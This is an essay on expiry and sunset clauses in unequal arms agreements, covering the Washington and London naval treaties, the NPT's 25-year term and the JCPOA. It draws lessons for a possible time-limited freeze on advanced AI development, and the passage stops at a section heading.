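# Sunset clauses and time-limited restrictions, from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Iran deal and a possible AI freeze

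## What an expiry date does in an unequal agreement

A sunset clause ends a restriction, or a whole agreement, on a stated date unless the parties act. Kouroutakis (2022), in *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law*, traces the name to the United States in the 1970s, where the civic group Common Cause wanted such clauses in domestic laws to make government more accountable. The device is much older. In 1838 Britain and the Ottoman Empire agreed on some tariffs for only 14 years.

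Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, drew a random sample of treaties and found that the typical one has a finite duration. Just over half of the environmental agreements and over 80 percent of the economic ones had an end date. In investment law, though not in arms control, a "sunset clause" does nearly the opposite. It keeps protections in force for existing investments after the treaty itself has ended, as Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Termination Agreement and Sunset Clauses* explains.

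Some well-known time-limited agreements are also unequal, in that they leave one party with more weapons, capability or rights than another. Examples are the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the US-Soviet missile freeze of 1972 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Each has a leading state, which is ahead in the restricted capability, and a trailing state, which is behind. Anyone who now proposes to halt work on advanced AI for a set number of years must judge, as the negotiators of those agreements had to, whether the expiry date will help the trailing state accept its position or give both sides a day to prepare for.

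### Four ways for a restriction to end

The simplest way to end an agreement is to set a fixed date. The founders of the European Coal and Steel Community gave their treaty a fifty-year term, which ran from 23 July 1952 to 23 July 2002. A restriction like this ends if nobody acts, so a party that wants to keep it must persuade the others before the date arrives. Many agreements soften this with an option to extend. The United States and Russia gave New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, a ten-year term. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) notes that they could extend it by up to five years if both agreed.

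The effect of an expiry date depends a good deal on who can extend the restrictions. Under the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, certain economic obligations on Germany were to end after five years unless the Council of the League of Nations decided at least twelve months earlier to extend them. Germany did not belong to the League in those years, so it had no say in whether the restrictions would end.

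A date can also require the parties to make a decision. Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT; text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs) provides for a conference 25 years after entry into force, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Both options kept the treaty in force, so the date was less of a threat than a plain expiry would have been. But it gave every party, including those without nuclear weapons, a vote to bargain with.

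A party can leave an agreement of indefinite duration only by withdrawing. The NPT's withdrawal clause lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it has to name those events. Helfer points out that arms control treaties are unusual in requiring this kind of explanation, but that they generally let the departing state judge whether its reasons suffice. Where a treaty has no exit clause, the default rule in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties intended it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on twelve months' notice. In a sample of 142 agreements that Helfer cites, 60 percent had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements had none.

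Indefinite agreements tend to last. States registered 5,416 multilateral agreements with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, and only 191 of them, or 3.5 percent, had lost a party through withdrawal. Helfer nonetheless counts 1,546 withdrawals over the period and regards them as an infrequent but regular part of treaty practice. A trailing state that accepts an unequal restriction without an expiry date should therefore expect to live with it for a long time, though it can still withdraw.

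In the fourth kind of ending, the restriction lifts when a stated condition is met, whatever the date. Some conditions are easy to check. For example, a customs convention on road transport ends if it has fewer than five parties for twelve months in a row. Others require judgement, and Kouroutakis warns that the parties may then disagree on whether the condition has been met. Lawyers have the same worry about domestic legislation, and *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (2025) discusses how such clauses affect the predictability of the law.

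Negotiators can combine a condition with a date. In the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA), the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, the European Union agreed to end its remaining proliferation-related sanctions after eight years, or once international inspectors had concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, whichever came first. The Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance* puts the eight-year mark in October 2023. Iran could bring that date forward by satisfying the inspectors, but would not delay it by failing to. If the deal had said "whichever is later" instead of "whichever is earlier", its terms would have been much harder for Iran.

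### A whole agreement or a part of it

Kouroutakis calls a sunset clause "entire" if every provision of a treaty lapses together and "sectional" if only some do. People easily lose this distinction in political debate, saying that a deal "expires" when they mean that one limit in it does. In the JCPOA, Iran accepted limits on its installed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) for ten years and on the level of enrichment for fifteen, and monitoring of its uranium ore concentrate for twenty-five. Its pledge never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date.

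Giving each restriction its own expiry date spreads the risk, because the restrictions don't all end at once. If inspections outlast the limits, the other side can still see what the formerly restricted state does. But each date is another occasion for dispute, and the first comes early.

Under the Vienna Convention, the termination of a treaty releases the parties from performing it further, but not from obligations that bind them independently. The expiry of a special limit may therefore leave a state bound by the same ordinary rules as its neighbours.

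### Unequal numbers, unequal status, and the difference between a freeze and a cap

These agreements are often unequal in numbers, where all parties may hold the weapon but some may hold more, or in status, where the parties fall into classes with different rights. The NPT is the standard example of unequal status. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so nothing a state does after that date can make it one under the treaty. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection of its nuclear activities.

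When an agreement limits one state to fewer ships or missiles, its expiry allows that state to build more, and the gap may then close or widen depending on what each side can afford. When an agreement gives one state a lower status, its expiry ends that status. The JCPOA provided for both kinds of change. Some of its numerical limits were to lapse, and the parties agreed that after successful implementation Iran's programme would be treated like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT. Iran would still have had the lower status that the NPT gives all such states.

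The effect also depends on whether the limit is a freeze or a cap. A freeze keeps each party at its current level, which preserves any gap between them. A cap sets a maximum, and parties below it may still build up to it. Suppose one state has 10 units of some weapon and another has 6. A freeze holds them at 10 and 6. A common cap of 10 stops the first state but lets the second build four more, so the second can catch up during the term if it can pay to. A common cap of 8 would require the first state to scrap two. Caps can also be unequal, and caps of 10 and 6 would produce the same totals as the freeze.

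Negotiators who are short of time have a good reason to prefer a freeze, since they only have to agree on when to stop, not on what a fair number would be. But the agreement then preserves whatever gap existed on that day, including any part of it that was an accident of timing. The US State Department, quoted by Kouroutakis, described the 1972 missile agreement as "a holding action", a five-year measure to limit competition while talks on a fuller agreement continued.

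### Ten units against six

If the two states with 10 and 6 units agree to a five-year freeze, how each can reasonably view it in year one depends on what would have happened without it.

If the leading state would have built two units a year and the trailing state one, five years of free competition would have ended at 20 units against 11, widening the gap from four to nine. The trailing state therefore benefits from the freeze and hardly needs the expiry date to accept it. The leading state has given up a larger lead for a smaller one that is certain and requires little spending.

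If the building rates are reversed, the trailing state would have overtaken its rival, 16 to 15, by the end of the term, so the freeze is a real sacrifice for it. It would probably refuse an indefinite freeze, which would keep it behind for good just as it was about to catch up. Under a five-year freeze, it would only have to wait. The leading state keeps its lead for five more years, and may hope that relations will improve before the freeze ends or that both sides will prefer to renew it.

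By year four, the starting position matters much less and both states are thinking about the expiry. Suppose that the freeze bans finished units but allows states to make parts, and that each state can stockpile enough parts for three units and assemble them within weeks of the expiry. The totals shortly afterwards would be as follows.

| Who has prepared | Leading state | Trailing state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
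| Neither | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Leading state only | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Trailing state only | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Both | 13 | 9 | 4 |

If both states prepare, the gap between them stays the same, and together they have paid for six more units. Each may still find it prudent to prepare. The trailing state fears being behind 13 to 6, and the leading state fears that its margin will shrink to one. Uncertainty about what the other has in its warehouses is enough to make each prepare, even if neither wants a race.

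A prudent government might reason differently in year four. Four years of honest inspection reports provide some reassurance, and if inspectors can count parts as well as finished units, each side can safely hold back for as long as the other does. Storing parts is also a waste of money if both states are confident that the freeze will continue. But the trailing state accepted 10 and 6 on the understanding that those limits would end, so it has little reason to renew them and may ask for 8 in exchange for signing. The leading state may take that request as an opening bid or as a warning that the freeze is finished. If it takes the request as a warning and starts preparing, its preparations will look like bad faith to the trailing state.

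The other ways of ending the agreement would change this reasoning. With no expiry date and a three-month withdrawal clause, there would be no recognisable year four and so no common deadline. The trailing state would also have no promised end to the restrictions, and a rival that had prepared quietly could leave whenever it chose. If the parties were required to decide on an extension, they would spend year four negotiating. If the agreement ended when a condition was met, the trailing state would work to meet it, and the leading state, if it had a say in the verdict, would be somewhat tempted to find it unmet.

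### Two claims about the date

The historical cases can test two claims in the example. The first is that a date makes inequality bearable because the inequality is temporary. Kouroutakis argues more generally that states are unwilling to limit their sovereignty forever, and that a limited duration can give them the common ground they need to agree at all. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes a case from the coffee trade. In the 1962 negotiations on export quotas, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers, whose output was rising fast, wanted room to grow. The negotiators agreed on a limited term with renegotiation at the end. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and by the 1983 agreement Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

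Koremenos concludes more broadly that a short term need not mean a weak commitment, since states often follow one finite agreement with another. Her earlier *Contracting around International Uncertainty* treats duration as a kind of insurance for states that might otherwise stay out, and in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) she builds a formal model of such renegotiation. The coffee case is persuasive but limited. A coffee exporter that misjudges the end of an agreement loses income, but a state that misjudges the end of an arms agreement may be exposed to attack, so it will worry more about the last year of the term.

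That difference is the basis of the second claim, that everyone knows from the date when to be ready. Preparation for expiry, meaning work done during the term to move fast when it ends, may be hidden, but it can also be legal. The JCPOA allowed Iran, from the end of the eighth year, to manufacture agreed numbers of advanced centrifuges without their rotors and to store them under inspection. Its drafters presented this as a gradual return to a normal civil programme, but a worried neighbour could read it as a timetable for such preparation.

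The two claims are compatible, because the first is mainly about why a state signs and the second about how it behaves later. The same clause could persuade the trailing state to sign in year one and unsettle both states in year four. Strong evidence for the first claim would be a trailing state that refused a permanent restriction but accepted the same one with an expiry date. Strong evidence for the second would be that the parties built or stockpiled more as the date approached, and timed this to the expiry. An increase alone would not be enough, since governments also rearm when relations worsen, which can happen in a treaty's last years for reasons unrelated to its expiry.

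## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 and the rush to build after them

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were enlarging their battle fleets. Congress had approved the biggest naval expansion in American history. Japan had adopted an "eight-eight" plan for sixteen large warships, all less than eight years old (Costlow, 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*). On 12 November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers stop building such ships, scrap many they already had and keep their fleets at a fixed ratio. Five powers signed a treaty along those lines on 6 February 1922.

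### The Washington terms

The treaty (printed in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. New ones could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Each power could keep certain named ships, and the treaty capped the total tonnage it could later build to replace them.

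| Power | Tonnage kept, after finishing permitted ships | Cap on replacement tonnage | Cap as share of US cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,850 | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 558,950 | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 33% |

The treaty capped the three largest navies at the well-known ratio of 5:5:3. It also came close to freezing capital ship construction. No party could lay down a capital ship until ten years after Hughes's speech, apart from two British ships and some French and Italian replacements. Contemporaries called this the building "holiday".

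Under Article XXIII, the Washington Naval Treaty could end no earlier than 31 December 1936, and it would end then only if a party gave notice at least two years before. Otherwise it would continue until two years after a party gave notice, or indefinitely if none did. Accounts of the treaty often omit this condition and say only that it expired in 1936. A party that gave notice a month after the deadline would delay the treaty's end by only a month. Notice from any one power ended the treaty for all five.

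### Why Japan accepted 60 percent

The Japanese navy wanted a fleet 70 percent the size of the American one. Its planners reckoned that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about 50 percent larger than the defending fleet. By that estimate, the American fleet would be too small to attack if Japan had 70 percent, since it would be only 43 percent larger, but large enough if Japan had 60 percent, which would make it 67 percent larger.

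Admiral Tomosaburō Katō, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, gave way on the ratio in exchange for limits on bases. In Article XIX the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. An American fleet off Japan would therefore have no nearby bases to resupply it. According to a history of the treaties published by the U.S. Naval Institute, this concession settled the bargain. Japan also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted it to scrap.

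Japan also had an economic reason to accept limits. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes Japanese moderates who feared that an arms race would burden the economy. Katō saw that a limit on Japan would also shrink the American fleet. Because the United States could outbuild it, Japan stood to gain from a freeze even without an end date, and there is little sign that the 1936 end date persuaded it to sign. American code-breakers were also reading Japanese cables, so Hughes's team had good evidence of the lowest limit Tokyo would accept.

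Many Japanese officers never accepted the result. On the day Japan took the 60 percent ratio, Vice Admiral Kanji Katō declared that war with America had begun. He opposed Tomosaburō Katō's policy, and after Tomosaburō's death in 1923 he built up a faction to fight for 70 percent.

### The 1930 treaty and the common end date

The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and the navies competed in those instead. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on limits. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed on limits in London in 1930, when governments were anxious to save money after the stock-market crash.

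The new treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, prolonged the battleship holiday. The powers agreed not to lay down replacements from 1931 through 1936, again with an exception for France and Italy. Britain was to remove five capital ships from service, the United States three and Japan one, which left them with 15, 15 and 9. The treaty also limited the United States to 18 heavy cruisers (those with 8-inch guns), Britain to 15 and Japan to 12.

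To get Japan to agree, the negotiators delayed part of the American total. The United States could not complete its last three heavy cruisers before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. By the Naval Institute's figures, Japan would have 72.2 percent of American strength in these ships in 1935, falling to a little over 60 percent in 1938. But the treaty expired on 31 December 1936, before the years when Japan's ratio would be lowest. It also provided for a conference in 1935 to frame a replacement, and stated that nothing in its terms would prejudice any party's position there. A Japanese government could therefore tell its critics that it had not accepted the ratio for good. These terms are better evidence than the Washington bargain that a date can make an unequal limit acceptable.

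The compromise did not satisfy the critics. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi argued that refusing it would start an arms race that Japan could not win, and he needed the Emperor's help to get it through. Six weeks after he succeeded, an assailant shot him, and he later died of the wound. Over the following years, Kanji Katō's allies drove the treaty's supporters out of the navy's influential posts.

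The London negotiators had also, perhaps without much thought, set the battleship holiday and the limits on smaller ships to expire on 31 December 1936, the first day on which the Washington caps could lapse.

### Notice and walkout

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it at the earliest opportunity. Tokyo had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but all had refused. In the accompanying note, Ambassador Saito wrote that his government wanted the "discontinuance of the ratio system" and had no intention of "naval aggrandisement" (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). While the government was preparing the notice, senior officers in Tokyo had joyfully sent the news by wireless to their squadrons and bases, according to the Waikato Times report *Washington Treaty* (1934).

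The American response was restrained, partly because the treaty plainly allowed what Japan had done. The day before the notice, Norman Davis, who headed the American delegation, sent a telegram, *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, advising against condemning Japan for something it had "a legal right to do". He wanted Washington to stress instead that the limits still had two years to run, during which the parties might agree on new ones.

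The conference to replace the treaties opened in London on 9 December 1935. Japan proposed a "common upper limit", a single cap for the three largest navies. The Washington treaty had allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, and Japan 315,000. A common cap at the higher figure would have let Japan build another 210,000 tons, and one at the lower figure would have made the United States and Britain each scrap that much. Japan said it hoped for a limit low enough to require large reductions in its own navy as well.

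Davis's telegram of 15 January 1936 records the American reply that equal navies would not provide equal security, because a country's safety also depended on distance, coastline and the possessions it had to protect. A Japanese fleet as large as the American one would dominate the western Pacific, since the United States had more to defend elsewhere. Davis proposed cutting all the navies in proportion, which would have kept the ratio. Japan's delegates left the conference that day.

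The argument from geography was reasonable, but it didn't address the Japanese complaint, which was at least partly about rank. The Naval Institute's history argues that years of bargaining had turned fleet sizes into measures of status as well as safety. If that is right, raising Japan's ratio from 60 to 65 percent would not have ended the quarrel. An American proposal to cut every fleet by a fifth would have left the ratios, and so the Japanese grievance, unchanged.

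### Preparing within the limits

The United States was the first of the three to announce a large programme. President Roosevelt signed the Vinson-Trammell Act on 27 March 1934, nine months before Japan gave notice. It authorised the navy to build up to the treaty limits, and provided for more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft over about eight years. Earlier presidents had left the American fleet well below its caps, so Japan's navy had been stronger relative to it than the treaty ratio implied. The Act was legal, but it threatened to reduce Japan to 60 percent of American strength in practice.

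Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, thought the United States could help keep the peace by building its navy up to the full treaty allowance. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Grew (1934) argued that Japanese policy rested on the belief that the United States would never do this, and he expected Tokyo to seek a compromise once it did. He noted that the army and navy already took about 47 percent of the Japanese budget, and predicted that Japan would "under no circumstances" invite a naval race.

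His despatch is dated 27 December 1934. That October, the Japanese Naval General Staff had already asked for designs of a battleship with 18.1-inch guns. The designers produced a first plan in March 1935 and many more before the final one in March 1937. The navy laid down the *Yamato*, the first ship of the class, on 4 November 1937. She displaced more than 60,000 tons, and the Japanese kept her size secret.

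The Washington treaty prohibited building or acquiring a ship over 35,000 tons but did not restrict designing one. Japan could therefore do most of the slow technical work while the limits held, including during the two-year notice period, which was meant to give the other parties time to respond. This is a clear historical case of preparation for expiry. It also makes Saito's assurance about naval aggrandisement hard to believe, although the design work did not commit the government to build.

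Britain prepared more openly. The naval history site Navy General Board describes a schedule, formally approved in January 1936, for laying down ten battleships by 1940–41. On 1 January 1937, the day after the building holiday ended, British yards laid the keels of two, the *King George V* and the *Prince of Wales*. The United States began its first new battleship, the *North Carolina*, that October.

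A treaty still restricted these British and American ships. After Japan left the conference, Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker agreement on 25 March 1936, which limited the size of ships and guns but no longer the number of ships. It was to run until the end of 1942, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. The 14-inch limit on battleship guns rose to 16 inches after Japan refused to accept it, and in 1938 the three powers raised the maximum battleship size to 45,000 tons because Japan would not disclose what it was building.

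### How far the date caused the race

The two keels laid on New Year's Day 1937 show that navies paid attention to treaty dates, but they do not prove that an expiry date sets off a race. Britain could have laid them down that day even if Japan had never given notice. The Washington treaty allowed ships to be replaced twenty years after completion, with keels laid up to three years earlier, and the 1930 treaty let each power keep any replacement rights it had postponed. By 1937 the British *Queen Elizabeth* class, completed in 1915 and 1916, was overdue for replacement. Fifteen years of almost no building had left the main navies with ageing ships to replace all at once.

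Some of the rush was therefore a backlog, which any long halt in building would produce. Under the Washington caps it need not have become a race, because each new ship would have had to replace an old one. The building became competitive because Japan chose to end those caps, which did not lapse automatically.

Historians differ on why it did. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, uses Japanese naval records to trace strong opposition among officers, especially on the Naval General Staff, back to the 1920s. The Japan Society's review of his work links this opposition to the refusal of the 70 percent ratio. Part of the navy therefore wanted to be rid of the limits long before the deadline. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* goes further, saying that the navy's leaders "wanted an arms race". That description fits Kanji Katō's faction,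 but not the ministers and admirals who defended the treaties at some personal risk.

The Japanese army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 strengthened the naval faction that opposed the treaties. Japan then left the League of Nations, and its relations with the United States worsened. Joseph Grew, the US ambassador in Tokyo, passed on a Dutch colleague's opinion that the navy wanted to match the army's deeds to keep its standing with the public. These pressures would have existed whatever the treaty's end date.

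Christopher Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982) concludes that the treaty system broke down because it was neither geographically nor technically comprehensive. By the mid-1930s Britain also had to plan against Germany, which was not a party, so Japan's departure does not account for all of Britain's ten battleships. The Naval Institute's history also emphasises economics. In the 1920s governments cut naval spending, hoping to restore prosperity, but in the 1930s they came to see warship orders as a stimulus.

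The same history reports Stephen Pelz's view that the race that ended at Pearl Harbor began with the failure of the London conference. That puts its start in January 1936, when the powers lost any real prospect of renewing the limits, almost a year before the limits expired. That spring, Norman Davis told a Senate committee that Japan had denounced the Washington treaty because of its rigidity (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936). His explanation is probably the weakest of these, because he was asking the senators to approve a looser treaty and Saito's note objected to the ratio itself.

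The best case for blaming the expiry date concerns politics more than shipbuilding. The Japanese navy knew from the treaties, years ahead, when it could reopen the ratio, and it used that time to prepare. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's public relations, finds that the navy began speaking for itself in the public debate in the middle of 1933, about eighteen months before the deadline for giving notice to end the treaty. Without a conference due in 1935, the treaty's defenders might have been able to let the subject rest.

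Yet the end date also restrained Japan. Except in wartime, parties to the Washington treaty had no right to leave before the end of 1936. Japan seized Manchuria and quit the League well before then, but laid down no new battleship until the building holiday ended. If the treaty had allowed withdrawal on two years' notice, Kanji Katō's faction could have pressed for it as early as 1930, and Japan might have built the *Yamato* sooner.

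## Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty was first given only 25 years

The naval treaties allowed Japan fewer battleships than its rivals, but under the NPT most countries were to have no nuclear weapons at all, while the five that had already tested them kept theirs. The United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote most of the text, at first proposed a treaty with no end date. Several of the countries best able to build a bomb objected, and in January 1968 the two superpowers offered them a 25-year term with a vote at the end.

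### What each class promised

In Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to make nuclear weapons or accept them, or control over them, from anyone else. The promise also covers nuclear explosives for civil engineering, because a device that can move earth can also be used as a bomb. Under Article III, these states open their civil nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that no material goes into weapons.

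The nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to acquire them. Goldschmidt's *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* points out that this was no real concession, because these states had nearly always followed that policy. They also did not have to accept inspections.

Article IV recognises all parties' "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Goldschmidt, who chaired the IAEA's board, sums up the bargain as a ban on nuclear explosions that permits everything else. A party may therefore enrich uranium and separate plutonium, although both processes can produce material for a weapon. West Germany, Japan and Italy cared a great deal about this article because they feared their nuclear industries would fall behind those of the Second World War's victors.

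Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. The *NPT Briefing Book* (2019), a reference work by the research centres CSSS and JMCNS, notes that the article does not oblige them to reach an agreement. Mexico had proposed a version that listed specific steps, but the superpowers dropped the list. The Soviet Union also rejected a Romanian proposal to give the nuclear powers five years to adopt concrete measures.

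The non-nuclear-weapon states' main promise, not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect at once, and inspectors could check it. The nuclear-weapon states' promise to disarm had no deadline, but a fixed treaty term would at least give the other states a set date to ask what progress had been made.

### From unlimited duration to 25 years

The American draft of August 1965 and the Soviet draft of the following month both proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. Both already contained the "supreme interests" withdrawal clause, which the drafters took from the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests.

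In 1965 Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that states without nuclear weapons renounce them only for a set period, and use that period to press the nuclear powers to disarm. *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, a history by the former Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (1999), reports that the West German chancellor strongly supported the idea. The non-aligned members of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, opposed the proposal because it placed no similar obligations on the nuclear powers.

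At least one senior American was also willing to consider a time limit. In August 1966 Adrian Fisher, then heading the US delegation in Geneva, suggested to Washington that the treaty run for five or ten years, with a conference shortly before it expired to decide whether to renew it. He thought West Germany would find this easier to accept than giving up nuclear weapons forever. Timerbaev found no record of a reply, and the United States did not change its position.

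During the consultations that followed, Italy and Japan asked for a right to leave if the nuclear powers made no progress towards disarmament within five years. In February 1967 Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, told the Italian ambassador that the Soviet Union would not negotiate on this. Rusk added that Italy seemed to be rejecting the whole idea of non-proliferation, according to a declassified internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025).

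On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty, still with no time limit. Six weeks later a West German diplomat, von Lilienfeld, took a list of eight complaints to the State Department. According to the telegram reporting the meeting, the U.S. Department of State's *NPT* (1967), he considered duration the key point for Germany and the other issues secondary. Under Secretary Rostow answered that the United States was not inflexible, but that a Soviet negotiator had repeatedly said the treaty should last 1,000 years. The United States preferred not to sponsor an amendment itself, and Rostow advised West Germany, which had no seat on the Geneva committee, to approach delegations that did.

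On 24 October Italy's delegate, Caracciolo, proposed a term of "X years", after which the treaty would renew automatically for every party that had not given notice six months before the expiry. He left the number open so that others could suggest one. He argued that unlimited duration would be an "iron corset" that might burst as conditions changed (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting*, 1967). Many in Geneva suspected that Italy was coordinating with West Germany, whose foreign minister, Willy Brandt, wrote to Rusk that month proposing five-year renewals.

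In November Switzerland, also outside the committee, asked for a definite period followed by a conference on renewal. The clause the superpowers presented on 18 January 1968 was closer to the Swiss proposal than to Italy's amendment, and it went into the treaty unchanged. The American delegate said the superpowers had considered the concerns about a treaty with no time limit, but had also wanted one that would last long enough to serve as a foundation for disarmament.

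Some states without nuclear weapons, including Canada and Egypt, supported unlimited duration. Egypt said it would accept the new clause only if it could not lead to the treaty's termination after 25 years. The pressure for a time limit came largely from industrial countries allied to the United States. The right to reconsider in 25 years mattered much less to a country with no prospect of building a bomb.

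### Why they would not promise forever

Acronym's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000) attributes the 25-year clause to West European doubts that the treaty would work. A country that renounced the bomb for good might later be surrounded by others that had not. This worry was reasonable in 1967, because China had tested a bomb three years earlier and neither China nor France was taking part in the negotiations.

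The allies also doubted that American protection would last. The withdrawal clause would help a state facing a sudden crisis, but the *NPT Briefing Book* explains that the allies did not think it covered a gradual change in the international situation or in American policy. A government might see its protector's commitment weaken over ten years without any single extraordinary event to point to. A fixed term would let it reconsider the treaty without proving an emergency.

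*The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), an American background paper, concluded that all of West Germany's difficulties with the treaty came from an unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear arms "for all time" without some prospect of overcoming Soviet opposition to German reunification. On this reading, the West Germans were protecting a bargaining chip and may have had no plan to build a bomb.

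Other governments were more concerned about unequal status. American intelligence reported strong unhappiness in Italy at the "second-class status" of states without nuclear weapons, and the Swiss said that such states could not tie their hands indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own arms. A fixed term did not reduce the inequality while the treaty was in force but, as with the 1930 naval treaty, it gave governments an answer to critics at home.

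The remaining uncertainty was how the treaty would affect civil technology. The Swiss thought it hardly conceivable to accept an unlimited commitment in a field that was changing so quickly. Germans worried about missing out on useful by-products of military research, and Australian officials feared the treaty would keep their nuclear industry "primitive". A fixed term would limit the damage if these fears proved right, but Article IV addressed them more directly by providing a clear right to civil technology.

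### The American case against a short term

American officials had considered the effects of an early exit date. In July 1967 they replied, through Rinaldo Petrignani, a counsellor at the Italian embassy, to an Italian proposal that any party be free to leave after the first review conference, about five years into the treaty. Two of Italy's three drafts required no reason for leaving. The third allowed a party to leave if it judged that the treaty's purposes were not being fulfilled, so exit would have depended on a condition that each state assessed for itself.

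The reply, attached to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967), warned that a party could begin preparing to acquire weapons while the treaty was still in force, then leave at the first opportunity. Others might feel they had to do the same in case an unfriendly neighbour was preparing too.

Petrignani thought inspections would prevent this. Robert Kranich, the American official, explained that the treaty prohibited making weapons but not preparing to make them. A party could run power reactors and stockpile plutonium, and inspectors would have nothing to object to until someone diverted the material. Americans called this the "eight months pregnant" argument, and Petrignani said he had never quite understood it before.

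The paper is an early example of treaty drafters arguing that an expiry date lets every state know when to be ready. It is also a prediction by a government defending its own draft. A State Department analyst pointed out in 1968 that the same danger existed without a date. A state could lawfully acquire most of what it needed, give three months' notice of withdrawal and build nuclear weapons openly. An expiry date would add a common deadline, giving each state reason to suspect that the others were preparing at the same time.

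The 25-year term postponed that problem. In 1970 a government had little reason to stockpile plutonium for use in 1995. With a five-year term, it would have had to think about the expiry almost from the start.

### How Article X(2) works

The superpowers also changed what would happen on the date. The main proposals differed as follows.

| Proposal | First term | At the end of the term |
|---|---|---|
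| Fisher's suggestion, August 1966 | Five or ten years | A conference decides whether to renew |
| US and Soviet drafts, August 1967 | Unlimited | Does not arise |
| Italian amendment, October 1967 | X years | The treaty renews itself for each party that has not given notice |
| Article X(2), January 1968 | 25 years | A majority chooses indefinite duration or a further fixed period or periods |

Unlike a plain expiry date, Article X(2) offers only choices that keep the treaty in force, at least for a time. Graham argues in *The Duration of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the conference could not end the treaty immediately, but could extend it for one last fixed period, after which it would lapse. It could also choose a series of periods, such as 25 years each, with a meeting before each new period to confirm that the treaty was working.

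The decision needed a majority of all the parties, not just of those attending. Graham counted 140 parties in 1989, so any option would then have needed 71 votes, and staying away would have had the same effect as voting against. The nuclear-weapon states had no veto over the decision, although they do have one over amendments, which need the approval of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state that is a party and every party on the IAEA's board.

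Article X(2) also gave individual states less freedom to leave than the Italian amendment would have. If West Germany had wanted to leave after 25 years while most other parties wanted to continue, the Italian amendment would have let it leave by giving notice. Under Article X(2), the majority could keep the treaty in force for everyone, and West Germany would have had to use the ordinary withdrawal clause and name the extraordinary events that justified its withdrawal.

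The clause does not state what would happen if no option won a majority. Graham argues that the treaty would continue until the parties decided otherwise, since no country in the negotiations had claimed it would end after 25 years. He was general counsel of the American arms control agency, which wanted the treaty to last. Others disagreed, including George Fischer, whose 1971 book Graham cites and who thought a majority could end the treaty after 25 years. In 1988, India, which was not a party to the treaty, and Nigeria, which was, both spoke of it as expiring in 1995.

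Graham is convincing about what the conference could choose, but less convincing about what would happen if it failed to choose. The drafts of August 1967 stated that the treaty "shall be of unlimited duration". The superpowers removed that sentence when they added the 25-year clause, and put in nothing to keep the treaty in force if the conference made no decision. This uncertainty probably gave more bargaining power to any party that wanted something in return for its vote. The conference chose indefinite duration in 1995.

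### Five-yearly reviews and three months' notice

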